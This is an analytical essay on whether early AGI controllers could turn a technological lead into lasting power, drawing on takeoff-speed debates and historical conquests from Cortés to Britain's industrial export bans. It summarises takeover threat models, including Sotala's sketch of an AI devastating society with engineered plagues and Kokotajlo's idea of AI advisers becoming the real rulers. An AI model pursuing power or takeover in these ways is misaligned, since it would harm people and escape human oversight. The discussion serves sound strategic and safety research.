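# Could the first controllers of gradually developed AGI exploit their lead?

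## What would it mean to exploit a lead in AGI, and why does gradual arrival matter?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people can, from writing software and running experiments to planning a military campaign. Its first controllers are whoever decides what the earliest such systems do. They could be a company, a state, a bloc of allied states, or a faction inside one of these. They would have a new kind of skilled workforce, which they could copy by running more computers and use to develop better AI. The question is whether they could turn that head start into lasting power over everyone else.

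Much depends on how fast the takeoff is, meaning the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. The Oxford researchers Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord call a takeoff fast if it takes days to months and slow if it takes years or decades. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses three classes: fast (minutes to days), moderate (months or years) and slow (decades or centuries). Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defines a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. For comparison, output growing at 3 per cent a year doubles in about 23 years.

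In a gradual takeoff, AI advances from roughly human level to far beyond it over years, through many steps and in several competing projects. This is moderate on Bostrom's scale and slow on Christiano's, but it can still be fast by everyday standards. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI goes from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, with significantly superhuman systems within a year after that.

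### Bostrom's argument: one project gets away

Bostrom models the growth rate of an AI system's intelligence as "optimization power" (the skilled effort that goes into improving it) divided by "recalcitrance" (how hard it is to improve). At first, human engineers supply nearly all the effort. Eventually the system supplies more than its makers and the rest of the world combined, a point Bostrom calls the crossover. Each gain in ability then adds to the effort behind the next gain, and this feedback loop is the intelligence explosion.

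How explosive the growth is depends on recalcitrance. If recalcitrance stays constant and the system does all the work of improving itself, its intelligence I grows exponentially: dI/dt = I/k, where k is a constant. If recalcitrance falls in proportion as I rises, and outsiders add a steady effort c, then dI/dt = (c + I) × I, which grows faster than any exponential. Bostrom starts this second case from a system that doubles in capacity every 18 months. After the crossover, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, capacity grows a thousandfold within 18 months, and the equation reaches infinity at month 18, though physical limits would intervene before that. He offers the curve as an illustration, and its shape depends mostly on the assumption about recalcitrance.

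Bostrom then compares the length of the takeoff with the usual gap between competitors. In six technology races between twentieth-century superpowers, including those for the atomic bomb and the first satellites, the runner-up trailed by about one month to five years. If a takeoff lasts days or weeks, a project with a lead of even a month or two will finish before any other begins, and its rivals will have effectively no comparable technology. Bostrom calls this a decisive strategic advantage, which he defines as technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination".

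Bostrom treats whether the leader would use that advantage as a separate question. The leader could suppress its competitors and form what he calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. Human organisations have reasons to hold back. A state will rarely stake all its territory on a small chance of a tenfold gain, moral rules forbid some actions regardless of the gain, and conspirators have to fear each other. If sixty people in a group of a hundred seize power, thirty-five of them may then turn on the other twenty-five. Conquest also brings heavy losses. Bostrom expected these constraints to work less well on a superintelligent AI with goals of its own, and he noted that a large enough technological lead would reduce the losses for anyone. A state that could disarm every other state without killing anyone would find that option far more tempting than nuclear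 war.

Bostrom conceded that if takeoff lasted decades, several projects would probably go through it side by side, and none would get an overwhelming lead. Takeoffs of intermediate length are less clear-cut. He imagines one that lasts a year, with nine months before the crossover and three months after, and a leader who is six months ahead. The leader reaches strong superintelligence in month 12, three months before the follower reaches even the crossover. So two projects can be in takeoff at the same time and one of them can still end up dominant. The example assumes that the explosive growth comes in the last quarter of the year and that nothing leaks to the follower in the meantime. Neither assumption is absurd, but a gradual takeoff makes both harder to defend.

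### Christiano's picture: rivals nearly as capable

The disagreement is older than Bostrom's book. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts a 2008 debate between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Hanson predicted that AI would change the world as the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions had, through the accumulated inventions of many people.

The best-known version of this view is Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018), which argues that somebody will build slightly worse AI first, because a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself. That AI would already transform the world, with economic growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great as the better version would bring. Whoever then built the better version would face rivals whose AI was only slightly worse. Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff*,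 a page of notes on this debate, reconstructs why that would prevent domination: the rivals could fight back with some effect, and they would soon reach the leader's earlier level, even if the leader had moved on by then. The same notes suggest that even Christiano would probably expect one side to win if a single AGI appeared in a world that had nothing like it.

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) summarizes the position he challenges, which holds that progress is continuous, that it spreads among many projects through trade and theft, and that coalitions form against whoever is in front. He quotes Christiano's slogan that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster.

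Size matters as much as speed. In *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's (2014) online reading group on Bostrom's chapter, Christiano considered a team with a budget of a billion dollars. If it became a thousand times more productive, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries, and even at ten thousand times it would have only a modest fraction of world output. He allowed that a company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources could end up with 90 per cent if the value of different resources changed abruptly, so that the capacity to do AI research made up most of the world's wealth. He thought this unlikely, because people would have to fail to see it coming.

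Continuous progress in the technology can still produce sudden jumps in what it can achieve, because some tasks have thresholds. An attack that would be unsafe when a system can find nine-tenths of an enemy's missiles might become safe once it can find them all. A takeoff could also be gradual up to about human level and sudden afterwards. The Issawiki notes explore this mixed case and quote the technologist Eric Drexler, who finds it extremely implausible that high-level AI would arrive without earlier systems that were already "potentially decisive when employed by some group of ingenious, well-resourced human actors". If Drexler is right, people could be fighting over a decisive lead before anyone has built full AGI.

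### Sotala's argument: a narrow edge may be enough

Kaj Sotala (2016) argued in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* that a sudden takeoff would be sufficient for a decisive advantage but isn't necessary, because what matters is whether some offensive capability exceeds everyone else's defences. In his example, an AI needs to outclass people only at biological warfare and be merely competent at logistics and production. It devastates human society with plagues, then builds its own infrastructure with drone factories that it bought legally.

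The argument relies on the claim that attack is easier than defence. Sotala borrows the security writer Bruce Schneier's point that a defender must succeed every time, while an attacker needs to succeed only once. New variants of a pathogen may cost little to make, but each one forces defenders to develop and distribute another vaccine. If attack is generally easier, a small advantage in one crucial field could be decisive, and the long dispute over how far machine intelligence can exceed the human level may be irrelevant.

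Sotala also notes that an AI that relies on power stations run by people gains nothing by killing those people, and that indiscriminate weapons endanger whatever the attacker shares with its victims. He adds that an attacker that cares about human lives needs subtler methods and therefore more skill. His attacker is an AI acting for itself, but human controllers would face all these limits sooner, because they catch diseases, depend on the world economy and presumably want something left to govern. The part of his argument about selective capabilities, such as the power to disable an opponent's command networks while leaving cities and factories intact, still applies to them. They could gain such an advantage during a gradual takeoff and would keep it until the defenders caught up.

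### From higher profits to world rule

"Exploiting a lead" covers outcomes that differ enormously in what they require.

| Degree of exploitation | What the first controllers gain | What everyone else keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Extra profit | High earnings from services that competitors cannot yet match | Their independence and, after a delay, similar technology |
| Bargaining power | Better terms in trade, alliances and treaties, because others want access | The ability to refuse |
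| Economic dominance | A large and perhaps growing share of world output | Their governments and weapons, with less money to pay for them |
| Ability to disarm rivals | The option of disabling other states' forces without ruinous retaliation | Independence, for as long as the leader leaves them alone |
| World rule | Lasting control over what other states may do | Whatever the leader allows |

Companies and countries with good technology often earn extra profit and win better terms, and we can expect more of the same without a theory of AGI. The dispute is about the rest of the table. Economic dominance might reinforce itself, which the research organisation RAND calls decisive economic advantage, and it might or might not lead to military superiority. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Decisive strategic advantage*, dominating rivals may be much harder than threatening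 to destroy them, because a ruler may have to be safe from future attacks as well as present ones. The entry also treats the advantage as relative to its time, since a technology that could have conquered the world of the year 1000 might achieve little against modern states.

A group can also hold a decisive advantage without using it to take over. In 2019, Kokotajlo put the chance of such an advantage at 30 per cent or more even in Christiano's kind of future, though he later found a serious flaw in his argument. He claimed only that one project might be able to take over. He thought a well-meaning project might instead help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AGI projects. That would still be a forceful use of the lead, though its stated aim would be to serve other people's interests.

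A lead that is about to expire puts pressure on its holder to use it. *My Takeaways From AI 2027* compares the leader's position with that of the United States in the late 1940s, when the mathematician John von Neumann wanted the country to attack the Soviet Union before the Soviets had nuclear weapons. The government did not follow his advice. The essay adds that superintelligence might make the temptation stronger by offering regime change without bloodshed.

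### Who the leader is

The leader in AGI could be a company or a government, and this difference matters throughout the debate. Even a company that owns the best AI in the world has its offices and data centres on some government's territory. Bostrom expected governments to nationalise any project that seemed close to a takeoff. In the discussion that Grace led, Christiano thought an economically dominant firm was much more likely to lose its assets to force than to take other people's assets without serious consequences.

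A large state starts with an army, a tax base and the legal right to command the companies inside its borders. Christiano is less sceptical that such a state could exploit a lead. Kokotajlo's later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* quotes Christiano as agreeing that a major world power could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress sped up. So the two men disagree less than they first appear to, and much of their disagreement is about small actors.

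A bloc of allied states could pool computing power, researchers and armed forces. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, focuses on the democracies as such a bloc and predicts that superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage. But the allies would have to agree on who controls the systems and what to do with them, and a member that feared its partners' victory almost as much as the enemy's could block any drastic plan.

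A faction faces the opposite problem, because it has few resources of its own and tries to command somebody else's. Grace remarked that even if the United States could have used its nuclear monopoly to dominate the world, a small group involved in the nuclear project would have found it hard to do so. Kokotajlo replies in effect that small groups often gain control of large ones. He imagines a corporation capturing the US government through AI-enhanced lobbying and activism, and perhaps some foul play, rather than going to war with it.

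### The four links

The first controllers of AGI must succeed at four steps if they want more than profit and good terms. They must keep their lead while others copy their work, hire their staff, spy on them and invent their own systems. They must turn better software into money, weapons, factories or political influence, often only as fast as construction and law allow. They must overcome resistance from rival states, nuclear deterrence, and opposition from their own government or public. And they must choose to act, knowing the consequences of failure and that their lead may not last.

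In a sudden takeoff, the first three links would occur as a single event, before the rest of the world could respond. If AGI arrives gradually, each link takes months or years, and others have AI too during that time. But the leader also has more time to build what software alone cannot supply, recruit allies and find the narrow edge that Sotala described.

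## When did a technological lead let a small power conquer larger ones?

Daniel Kokotajlo's case for taking short leads seriously rests on a conjecture. He suggests that before the Industrial Revolution, a country 30 years ahead of its rivals in technology often could not dominate them, but that during it and afterwards, 30 years would have been enough. If Christiano's slogan is right and progress becomes 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of four months to three years would give the same advantage. Kokotajlo thinks a one-year gap is normal for technology projects today, so an ordinary lead could become decisive.

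He doesn't claim to be a historian, and the 30-year figure is a rough guess. Past conquests are only a rough test of that guess, because most conquerors had advantages besides better weapons.

### A modern army sent back 29 years

Kokotajlo compares the strength of states across time using the Elo rating from chess, in which the gap between two players' scores predicts how often the stronger one wins. A player who is d points ahead can expect to score 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game, so a lead of 400 points gives about 91 per cent. He estimates that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points stronger than Poland, and he thinks it was also about 400 points stronger than the entire world of 1910. He asks the reader to imagine the havoc Germany would cause if the whole country travelled back to that year. He claims that on several occasions in the past 300 years, one state could have taken over the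 whole world of 30 years earlier.

His evidence is mostly about weapons. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. Fighter planes sent back 30 years could shoot down opponents until their own ammunition ran out. He adds that any of the great powers of 1910 could have taken all of Africa, Asia and South America if the other great powers had let it.

A reader of the post objected that the Germany of 1939, moved to 1910, would soon lose its ability to wage war. It depended on foreign trade, including goods from the Soviet Union that Tsarist Russia could not have supplied. Its tanks would advance quickly, but its reserves of fuel and ammunition would run out before it finished conquering western Europe, and the industry of 1910 could not have produced enough fuel and steel of the right quality to replace them. Kokotajlo answered that Germany would conquer western Europe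 first and use the factories there, or else reorganise its own economy within a year or two. After the reader explained the supply problem further, Kokotajlo conceded that the objection might be right.

The same reader recommended Martin van Creveld's history of military logistics, *Supplying War*, and took from it that European armies before the First World War lived mostly on forage and captured equipment. By 1914, guns and railways differed so much between countries that an invader could no longer simply use what it seized. Tanks also need fuel, unlike steel swords. Industrial progress may therefore have made a 30-year lead deadlier but harder to use far from home. AGI would be more like a tank than a sword, because it needs chips, electricity and spare parts from a large economy.

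The reader's other example was the American invasion of Afghanistan in 2001. Most of the serious weapons there dated from the war against the Soviet Union, which had ended in 1989, so the technological gap was close to the one in the conjecture. The United States won battles easily, but it wanted a lasting change of government, and it suffered a political defeat.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

The most famous conquerors with small forces lived well before the Industrial Revolution, when, according to the conjecture, a technological lead should have mattered less. In a 2020 post, Kokotajlo presents three of them as precedents for an AI takeover.

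Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, more than 200,000 of them in its island capital, Tenochtitlan. Cortés took the emperor hostage and ruled through him for a time, but in 1520 the Aztecs rebelled and drove the Spaniards out with heavy losses. He came back in 1521 and took the city after a three-month siege.

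By then Cortés had a much larger army. The economic historian Philip Hoffman (2015), in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, counts 904 Europeans and some 75,000 Native Americans on the Spanish side, so the Europeans made up little more than 1 per cent of the force. Cortés also had thirteen small armed galleys, which his men built some fifty miles away and his allies carried to the lake in pieces. The galleys defeated the Aztec canoes, cut off the city's food and shelled buildings from the canals.

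Hoffman thinks the conquest required both Spanish technology and local allies. Neither the Aztecs' enemies nor a few hundred Spaniards could have taken Tenochtitlan alone. Spanish weapons could open a breach in the Aztec lines, and the allies had the numbers to exploit it. Hoffman counts the allies' decision to join Cortés as evidence of the technology's power, since they had good reason to side with him only if he looked likely to win.

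Smallpox reached the Aztec capital late in 1520 and killed the ruler, which left an inexperienced successor to face the siege. It killed Cortés's allies too, but he could replace their dead leaders with men loyal to him. Disease clearly helped Cortés, though enough Aztec warriors survived to hold the city for three months.

Francisco Pizarro had even fewer soldiers, only 167, and no native allies when he entered the Inca empire in 1532, just as a civil war was ending. He surprised an imperial bodyguard of 5,000 to 6,000 men, captured the emperor Atahualpa, collected a ransom of 13 tons of silver and more than 6 tons of gold, and then executed him. The guns mattered less than horsemen with swords and lances, who could scatter foot soldiers and cut them down. More than half of Pizarro's men had probably fought Native Americans before. An epidemic had killed the previous Inca ruler and helped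 start the civil war, but Hoffman doubts that it was smallpox, which had probably not yet reached Peru.

The Spanish captured the emperor much faster than they secured the empire. In 1536 the Incas began a year-long siege of Cuzco with more than 100,000 men, but 190 Spaniards held out with the help of native allies. Elsewhere, the Incas wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements. Kokotajlo dates complete Spanish dominance to 1572, forty years after Pizarro arrived.

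The third conqueror, Afonso de Albuquerque, fought for Portugal in the Indian Ocean, where disease gave Europeans no advantage and several of his enemies had more cannons than he did. He usually commanded about a thousand European soldiers. By 1513 he had carried out most of a plan to seize the ports that controlled the region's trade. The Portuguese captured Malacca, in present-day Malaysia, from a force nearly twenty times the size of their own, then built a European-style fortress there that withstood a siege in 1568, when its defenders were outnumbered ten to one. Their ships, armour and guns were somewhat better than those of their enemies. But they wanted ports, and did not try to conquer the great land empires.

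Kokotajlo argues that better technology alone doesn't explain these conquests. If Cortés had given all his equipment to 500 local warriors and trained them to use it, he doubts that they would have conquered Mexico. He suspects that the conquerors also needed experience. The Portuguese had been seizing African ports for about a century, and Pizarro could copy Cortés, whereas Atahualpa had never met anyone who would kidnap an emperor at a parley. Kokotajlo concludes that a small group with moderately better technology and moderately better judgment can sometimes conquer a much larger society, even while the group's members fight each other. Cortés, for example, was disobeying his superiors and had to defeat a Spanish force twice the size of his own that came to arrest him.

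In his AI version, two groups of people are in conflict and one of them has AI advisers. That side might win with better drone software, cyberattacks, intelligence analysis and propaganda, without any new physical weapon, and the advisers might end up as the real rulers. He thinks a modestly better AI might be enough in a slow takeoff with many weaker AIs around.

It is doubtful that the technological lead was modest, at least in the Americas. Horses, steel and gunpowder were new to the Aztecs and Incas. A commenter on the post cited a military historian who put Native American military technology thousands of years behind that of Old World farming societies. The defenders also had no way to know what the Spaniards had done elsewhere. In a gradual takeoff, rivals would have recent versions of the same technology and would know much about what it can do. Their position would be closer to that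 of the Indian Ocean states, which lost valuable ports but kept their territory.

### Gunboats in China and machine guns in Sudan

In the First Opium War (1839–1842), Britain, an industrial power, defeated China, the largest state in Asia. Britain sent the *Nemesis*, an iron paddle steamer owned by the East India Company. Its shallow draught let it enter rivers where ordinary warships could not safely go, and it could tow sailing ships into position against wind and current. China's coastal forts and war junks could not counter it. In July 1842 a British force of roughly 10,000 soldiers took Zhenjiang, where the canal that carried grain to Beijing crossed the Yangtze. In August the Chinese government signed a treaty that gave Britain Hong Kong, access to five ports and a large indemnity.

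Disease hurt the invaders here. Fever and dysentery killed hundreds of British and Indian troops on the island of Zhoushan. Britain had Chinese suppliers and pilots but no allied army like that of Cortés. Much of its advantage came from organisation. The Chinese army had about 800,000 men on paper, but they were spread across the empire in local garrisons, and officials sent the emperor false reports of victories. Ships let the British choose where to fight, so they met only a fraction of those troops at a time.

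The Jiangnan Arsenal in Shanghai launched its first steamship in 1868, with the help of foreign engineers, 29 years after the launch of the *Nemesis*. Britain's lead of about 30 years, in the middle of the Industrial Revolution, gave it far better terms of trade and one small colony. China kept its government, though it lost further wars. According to Caltech Magazine's *The Power of Gunpowder* (2016), China, Japan and the Ottoman Empire were among the very few places that had escaped European colonisation by 1914.

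The Battle of Omdurman, near Khartoum, is much closer to the kind of mismatch Kokotajlo imagines. On 2 September 1898 an army of 25,800 under the British general Herbert Kitchener fought between 35,000 and 52,000 soldiers of the Mahdist state, an Islamic government that had ruled Sudan since the 1880s. EBSCO's *Battle of Omdurman* gives about 10,000 Sudanese casualties, against 48 dead and 434 wounded on Kitchener's side, a ratio of roughly 20 to 1. Most of the Mahdists had spears, swords or old rifles. According to HistoryNet, British artillery opened fire on the first attack at 3,000 yards, Maxim machine guns cut down the front ranks as they came closer, and the attackers retreated after some 4,000 casualties.

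Technology accounts for most of that ratio, but Kitchener needed much more than machine guns to reach the battlefield. Most of his soldiers were African. British Battles' *Battle of Omdurman* counts 17,600 Egyptian and Sudanese troops and 8,200 British ones, along with ten armed steamers on the Nile. He advanced from 1896 to 1898, building a railway as he went, according to Weapons and Warfare. The Mahdist ruler, known as the Khalifa, had also made enemies among his own subjects. His troops had sacked Metemma, a town of the Ja'alin people, in 1897, and some Ja'alin fought on Kitchener's side. The Khalifa then used his larger army badly, sending it across open ground in daylight.

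In an earlier campaign, in November 1883, the Mahdists destroyed an Egyptian army of about 10,000 men that had modern rifles and artillery and was led by a British officer, William Hicks. They harassed it on a long march through dry country until it was short of water, and then surrounded it. In January 1885 they captured Khartoum. The side with better weapons lost badly when it could not supply its troops, and won in 1898 with a railway, gunboats and two years of preparation.

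### Ethiopia and Japan acquired the weapons in time

In March 1896, two and a half years before Omdurman, Italy lost a war in which it should have had a similar advantage. The Ethiopian emperor Menelik II had spent years buying modern rifles and artillery from European dealers and governments, including the Italian government. At Adwa he brought perhaps 100,000 men, most with firearms, against fewer than 18,000 Italian and Eritrean troops. The Italians advanced at night in separate columns with poor maps, lost contact with one another, and fought one at a time. About 6,000 of their men died. The Ethiopians lost several thousand too, but Italy recognised their independence that October.

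Ethiopia could not manufacture those rifles. Italy was decades ahead in manufacturing, but the gap on the battlefield was small because Ethiopia could buy modern weapons from other European countries. France and Russia were Italy's rivals and had little reason to refuse to sell. Menelik also persuaded most of the regional rulers to fight together, which denied the Italians the local allies they had counted on.

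His success did not last, because Ethiopia had bought the products of an industrial economy without building one. Italy invaded again in October 1935 with aircraft, tanks and poison gas, and took the capital seven months later. Similarly, a country that buys or steals a recent AI model might be able to defend itself for a while but would still need someone else to supply the next model.

Japan learned to make the technology itself. Its officials studied China's defeat, and in 1842 they relaxed an order to fire on foreign ships. When the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived in 1853 with four warships, two of them steamers, the government had no navy that could oppose him and soon agreed to a treaty. Reformers overthrew the old regime in 1868 and formed the Meiji government, which hired foreign experts, sent students abroad, introduced conscription and built arsenals and shipyards. By 1895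 Japan had defeated China. In May 1905, 52 years after Perry arrived, its fleet destroyed a Russian one at Tsushima and lost only three torpedo boats.

Japan had advantages that the Aztecs lacked, including an educated elite, a commercial economy and a government that could tax and conscript people. It could also see what had happened to China. The Western powers mostly wanted trade and coaling stations from Japan, so none of them attempted a full conquest while it was weak. A gradual takeoff would give countries that fall behind some of the warning that Japan had, but it is unclear whether they would have anything like fifty years to respond.

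### Hoffman, Headrick and Sharman on technology

Hoffman gives technology a large part in these events, but he defines it broadly. His "gunpowder technology" includes swords, training, supply and administration as well as firearms, armed ships and fortresses. In his account, Europe's rulers repeatedly fought one another for territory, money and glory, and improved their armies by learning from each war. In the 1780s Britain spent about 12 per cent of its national income on its military and France more than 7 per cent, well over twice the Chinese share.

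Europe kept its lead even though other states copied its innovations. The Ottomans made excellent artillery in the early sixteenth century. Chinese soldiers used volley fire, in which ranks take turns shooting and reloading, about two centuries before Europeans did. Eighteenth-century Indian states fought constantly and quickly adopted the latest weapons, but most of the innovations still came from Europe. States outside Europe could adopt any particular improvement, but Europeans made new ones in the meantime. This suggests that a leader can stay ahead even when its ideas leak.

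In *The Tools of Empire* (1981), the historian Daniel Headrick argues that in the nineteenth century steamboats carried Europeans up the rivers of Asia and Africa, quinine protected them from malaria, and breech-loading rifles and machine guns then made conquest easier. The combination mattered because Europeans had guns long before they had effective protection against malaria, and until then disease kept most of them out of tropical Africa.

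The political scientist Jason Sharman (2018), in *Myths of military revolution*, argues that military innovation mattered little before industrialisation. Overseas expeditions of a few hundred men lacked the huge drilled armies and other features that define the military revolution in Europe. In his view, Europeans expanded because they found local allies and, above all, deferred to powerful Asian and African states. His book *Empires of the Weak* (2019) develops the argument. A reviewer in the New York Journal of Books writes that the conquistadors owed their victories to local alliances and European diseases, and that the book reads like a refutation of Hoffman, although the reviewer doubts that Sharman had read him.

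Part of this dispute is about words, because Hoffman counts discipline and supply as technology. But Hoffman and Sharman also disagree about what would have happened without the Europeans' equipment. Hoffman is more convincing on Tenochtitlan, which the Aztecs' enemies had failed to take on their own. Sharman's account fits the Indian Ocean better, because the Portuguese could dominate shipping there but had to coexist with the states on land. Neither account fits every case, and StrategyPage complains that Sharman doesn't explain how Britain won a large territorial empire in India during the eighteenth century.

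Sharman and Hoffman disagree much less about the nineteenth century. Sharman accepts that industry, better weapons and medicine gave Europeans control of most of the globe, though he stresses that it lasted barely a hundred years. Hoffman estimates that Europeans held 35 per cent of the world's land in 1800 and 84 per cent in 1914, including Europe itself. By those figures, they gained nearly twice as much land after 1800 as before it. Yet Daudin (2016), reviewing Hoffman's book in *Philip T. Hoffman, Why did Europe conquer the World?*, places most of the conquest before the Industrial Revolution. Either view can be defended, because Hoffman's own recalculation for 1800 ranges from 36 to 51 per cent, depending on how much of the land that Europeans claimed in the Americas and Russian Asia they actually controlled. At 51 per cent, most of the expansion came before 1800.

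### Famous victories and the size of the lead

Cortés, Pizarro and Omdurman are all cases where the side with the technological lead won, so generalizing from them risks selection bias. Kokotajlo anticipates the charge of cherry-picking and replies that three such conquests by people from one small region within a few decades can hardly be luck, and that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas. He also says that he predicted he would find a third case, then went looking and found Afonso, whom he had never heard of.

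That is a good reply to the suggestion that the conquistadors were merely lucky. It is weaker evidence of how often a small, better-armed force fails, and he is wrong to imply that failures were rare. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated on the Mexican coast in 1520, landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and four of them made it back to Mexico. Hernando de Soto led some 600 men through the same region from 1539, died there, and left no colony. Hoffman also cites the Angolan kingdom of Ndongo, which the Spanish and Portuguese failed to conquer, and the nomads of the American Plains, who adopted European weapons and fought a successful guerrilla war into the nineteenth century. Empires with one capital and one emperor were in some ways easier targets, because an invader who seized the centre could give orders to everyone else.

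The sample can also mislead in the other direction. Adwa and Meiji Japan are famous because they were exceptions, and by 1914 Europeans had defeated most of the countries they tried to conquer. A fair test would require a list of every encounter between a small force with better technology and a larger society, with the size of the gap and the result. None of these authors has compiled such a list, so we can't use the cases to estimate the probability that a power with a lead of a certain length will succeed.

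These cases suggest that the required lead depends on the aim. The Portuguese took ports with a slight advantage in ships and guns. Britain won concessions from China with a lead of about 30 years in steamships. Kitchener destroyed a state, but his opponents had mostly missed the previous half-century of progress in firearms, and he could recruit most of his army locally. In each case, the gap that mattered was between the weapons the two sides brought to the fight, which can be much smaller than the gap between the weapons they know how to make.

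History therefore supports the second half of Kokotajlo's conjecture where an industrial power fought a country that had neither built nor bought modern weapons. The claim about the whole world is much broader, and history can't test it directly because no industrial state was ever 30 years ahead of all the other great powers. Converting the lead to AI time also assumes that AI would speed up construction and transport about as much as research. Kitchener spent two years on his railway, supplies and advance up the Nile, and if AI speeds up that kind of work much less than research, a four-month lead could end before its holder was equipped to fight.

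## Why did Britain's industrial lead and America's nuclear monopoly stop short of world domination?

Britain in the mid-nineteenth century and the United States in the late 1940s came closer than any other modern states to leading all the other great powers at once. Britain's broad industrial lead lasted for generations, and the United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years. Both gained a great deal, but neither came to rule the world, partly because of limits on what they could do and partly because of what they chose to do. The distinction matters because AGI might remove some of those limits without changing what leaders choose.

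### Britain at its peak

Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide* gives these estimates of shares in world manufacturing, in per cent.

| | 1750 | 1800 | 1860 | 1880 | 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1.9 | 4.3 | 19.9 | 22.9 | 18.5 |
| United States | 0.1 | 0.8 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 23.6 |
| Germany | 2.9 | 3.5 | 4.9 | 8.5 | 13.2 |
| China | 32.8 | 33.3 | 19.7 | 12.5 | 6.2 |
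| South Asia | 24.5 | 19.7 | 8.6 | 2.8 | 1.7 |

In 1860 Britain had about 2 per cent of the world's people but made a fifth of the world's manufactured goods. In the newest industries, such as machine-spun cotton, its factories supplied perhaps two-thirds of world output. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated that British industrial output per head that year was more than twice Belgium's and three times America's. All of these figures are reconstructions, and the early ones for Asia are especially rough.

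Britain's industrial lead paid for a navy that no other country could match for most of the nineteenth century. It also helped Britain open markets on its own terms, as in China after the First Opium War. By the early twentieth century the British Empire covered nearly a quarter of the world's land. Competition from British factories badly hurt Indian manufacturing, and India's British rulers would not protect it with high tariffs. South Asia's share of world manufacturing would have fallen anyway as other regions industrialised, but Bairoch estimates that Indian industry per head also fell, from 7 in 1750 to 2 in 1913, on a scale where Britain in 1900 is 100. Industry can't explain the whole empire, because the East India Company took control of Bengal in the 1750s and 1760s, before Britain had many factories.

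Britain had far less success against other great powers. In the Crimean War of the 1850s, Britain, France and the Ottoman Empire together needed almost a year to take one Russian naval base, Sevastopol. In 1864 British ministers wanted to protect Denmark from Prussia and Austria, but they had no army capable of it and no ally willing to help. The navy could blockade a continental state and ruin its overseas trade, but it could not occupy the country.

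Britain's restraint was partly a choice, because it could have afforded a much larger army. After the Napoleonic Wars it usually spent 2 or 3 per cent of its national income on its forces, compared with 12 per cent in the 1780s. Many of its politicians thought that trade brought most of the benefits of empire without the cost of governing, and they were reluctant to tax voters for conquests. But a larger army would probably not have been enough to rule the world. Even at Britain's peak, more than three-quarters of the world's manufacturing was elsewhere, and an attempt to conquer Europe would probably have united the other powers against Britain, as Napoleon's attempt had united them against France.

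### Export bans and Samuel Slater

Britain tried for more than a century to keep its technology at home. A law of 1719 forbade craftsmen to emigrate to rival countries. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) lists later acts that covered textile machinery, then the metal trades, and by 1786 the equipment of papermakers, glassmakers, potters and leather workers. In 1799 Parliament added a ban on enticing coal miners abroad.

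At first, the technology was mostly in people's heads. A history from Grove Atlantic explains that there were few reliable textbooks or journals, so the best way to steal a technique was to bribe a skilled workman to leave his employer. French agents did this regularly. Routledge's *Industrial Espionage and Technology Transfer* describes how France kept recruiting important British workers and acquiring British machinery throughout the eighteenth century, despite the 1719 act.

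The most famous emigrant, Samuel Slater, had been an apprentice in an English cotton mill that used the spinning machinery of Richard Arkwright, who had patented his water-powered frame in 1769. American bounties for people with such skills attracted Slater, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *How Industrial Espionage Started America's Cotton Revolution*. In 1789, aged 21, he left England for the United States disguised as a farmer, according to the National Park Service's *Samuel Slater*. Britain also banned the export of technical drawings, so he relied on what he had learned.

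Moses Brown, a Rhode Island merchant, already had a spinning frame when Slater wrote to him. Two Scotsmen who had seen Arkwright's system but never run a mill had directed its construction, and City Journal reports that it worked poorly. Slater rebuilt the machinery with money from Brown's family firm and help from local craftsmen. Lehigh University's *Samuel Slater* dates the first successful American cotton mill, at Pawtucket, to 1793. That was 24 years after Arkwright's patent, but it is hard to know how much of the delay the bans caused, because the Americans had also fought a war and had little industry.

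Britain enforced its bans poorly. A blog post on Jeremy's research, *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, notes that smugglers loaded heavy machines at major ports and could buy insurance against discovery. British diplomats rarely identified offenders abroad, apart from one energetic consul in Philadelphia. As the technology changed, rivals needed first an individual craftsman, then a small team of specialists, and later the machine tools that made other machines, but the government was slow to shift its attention from people to blueprints and hardware.

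Many manufacturers also opposed the policy. Grace's Guide's *Expatriate British Engineers in the Industrial Revolution* gives two of their reasons: the bans reduced their sales and encouraged other countries to develop their own machinery. Parliament let artisans emigrate freely from 1824 and ended the restrictions on machinery exports in 1843. Jeremy concludes that the policy had become increasingly contradictory and impossible to enforce. Britain therefore lost control of its technology mainly because it could not stop the leaks, but it also chose to sell it, and British investors later financed railways and industry in the countries that were catching up.

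### How the United States and Germany caught up

By Bairoch's estimates, the United States did not reach Britain's 1860 level of industry per head until about 1900, a lag of 40 years. But it was growing so much faster by then that it overtook Britain within another 13 years, scoring 126 to Britain's 115 in 1913. Germany was still behind on this measure, at 85, but it had more people than Britain, and its total industrial output was larger by 1913. The Modern History Sourcebook puts Britain's share of world industrial output that year at 14 per cent. Britain mined about fifteen times as much coal as Germany in the early 1820s, but only about one and a half times as much by the early 1900s.

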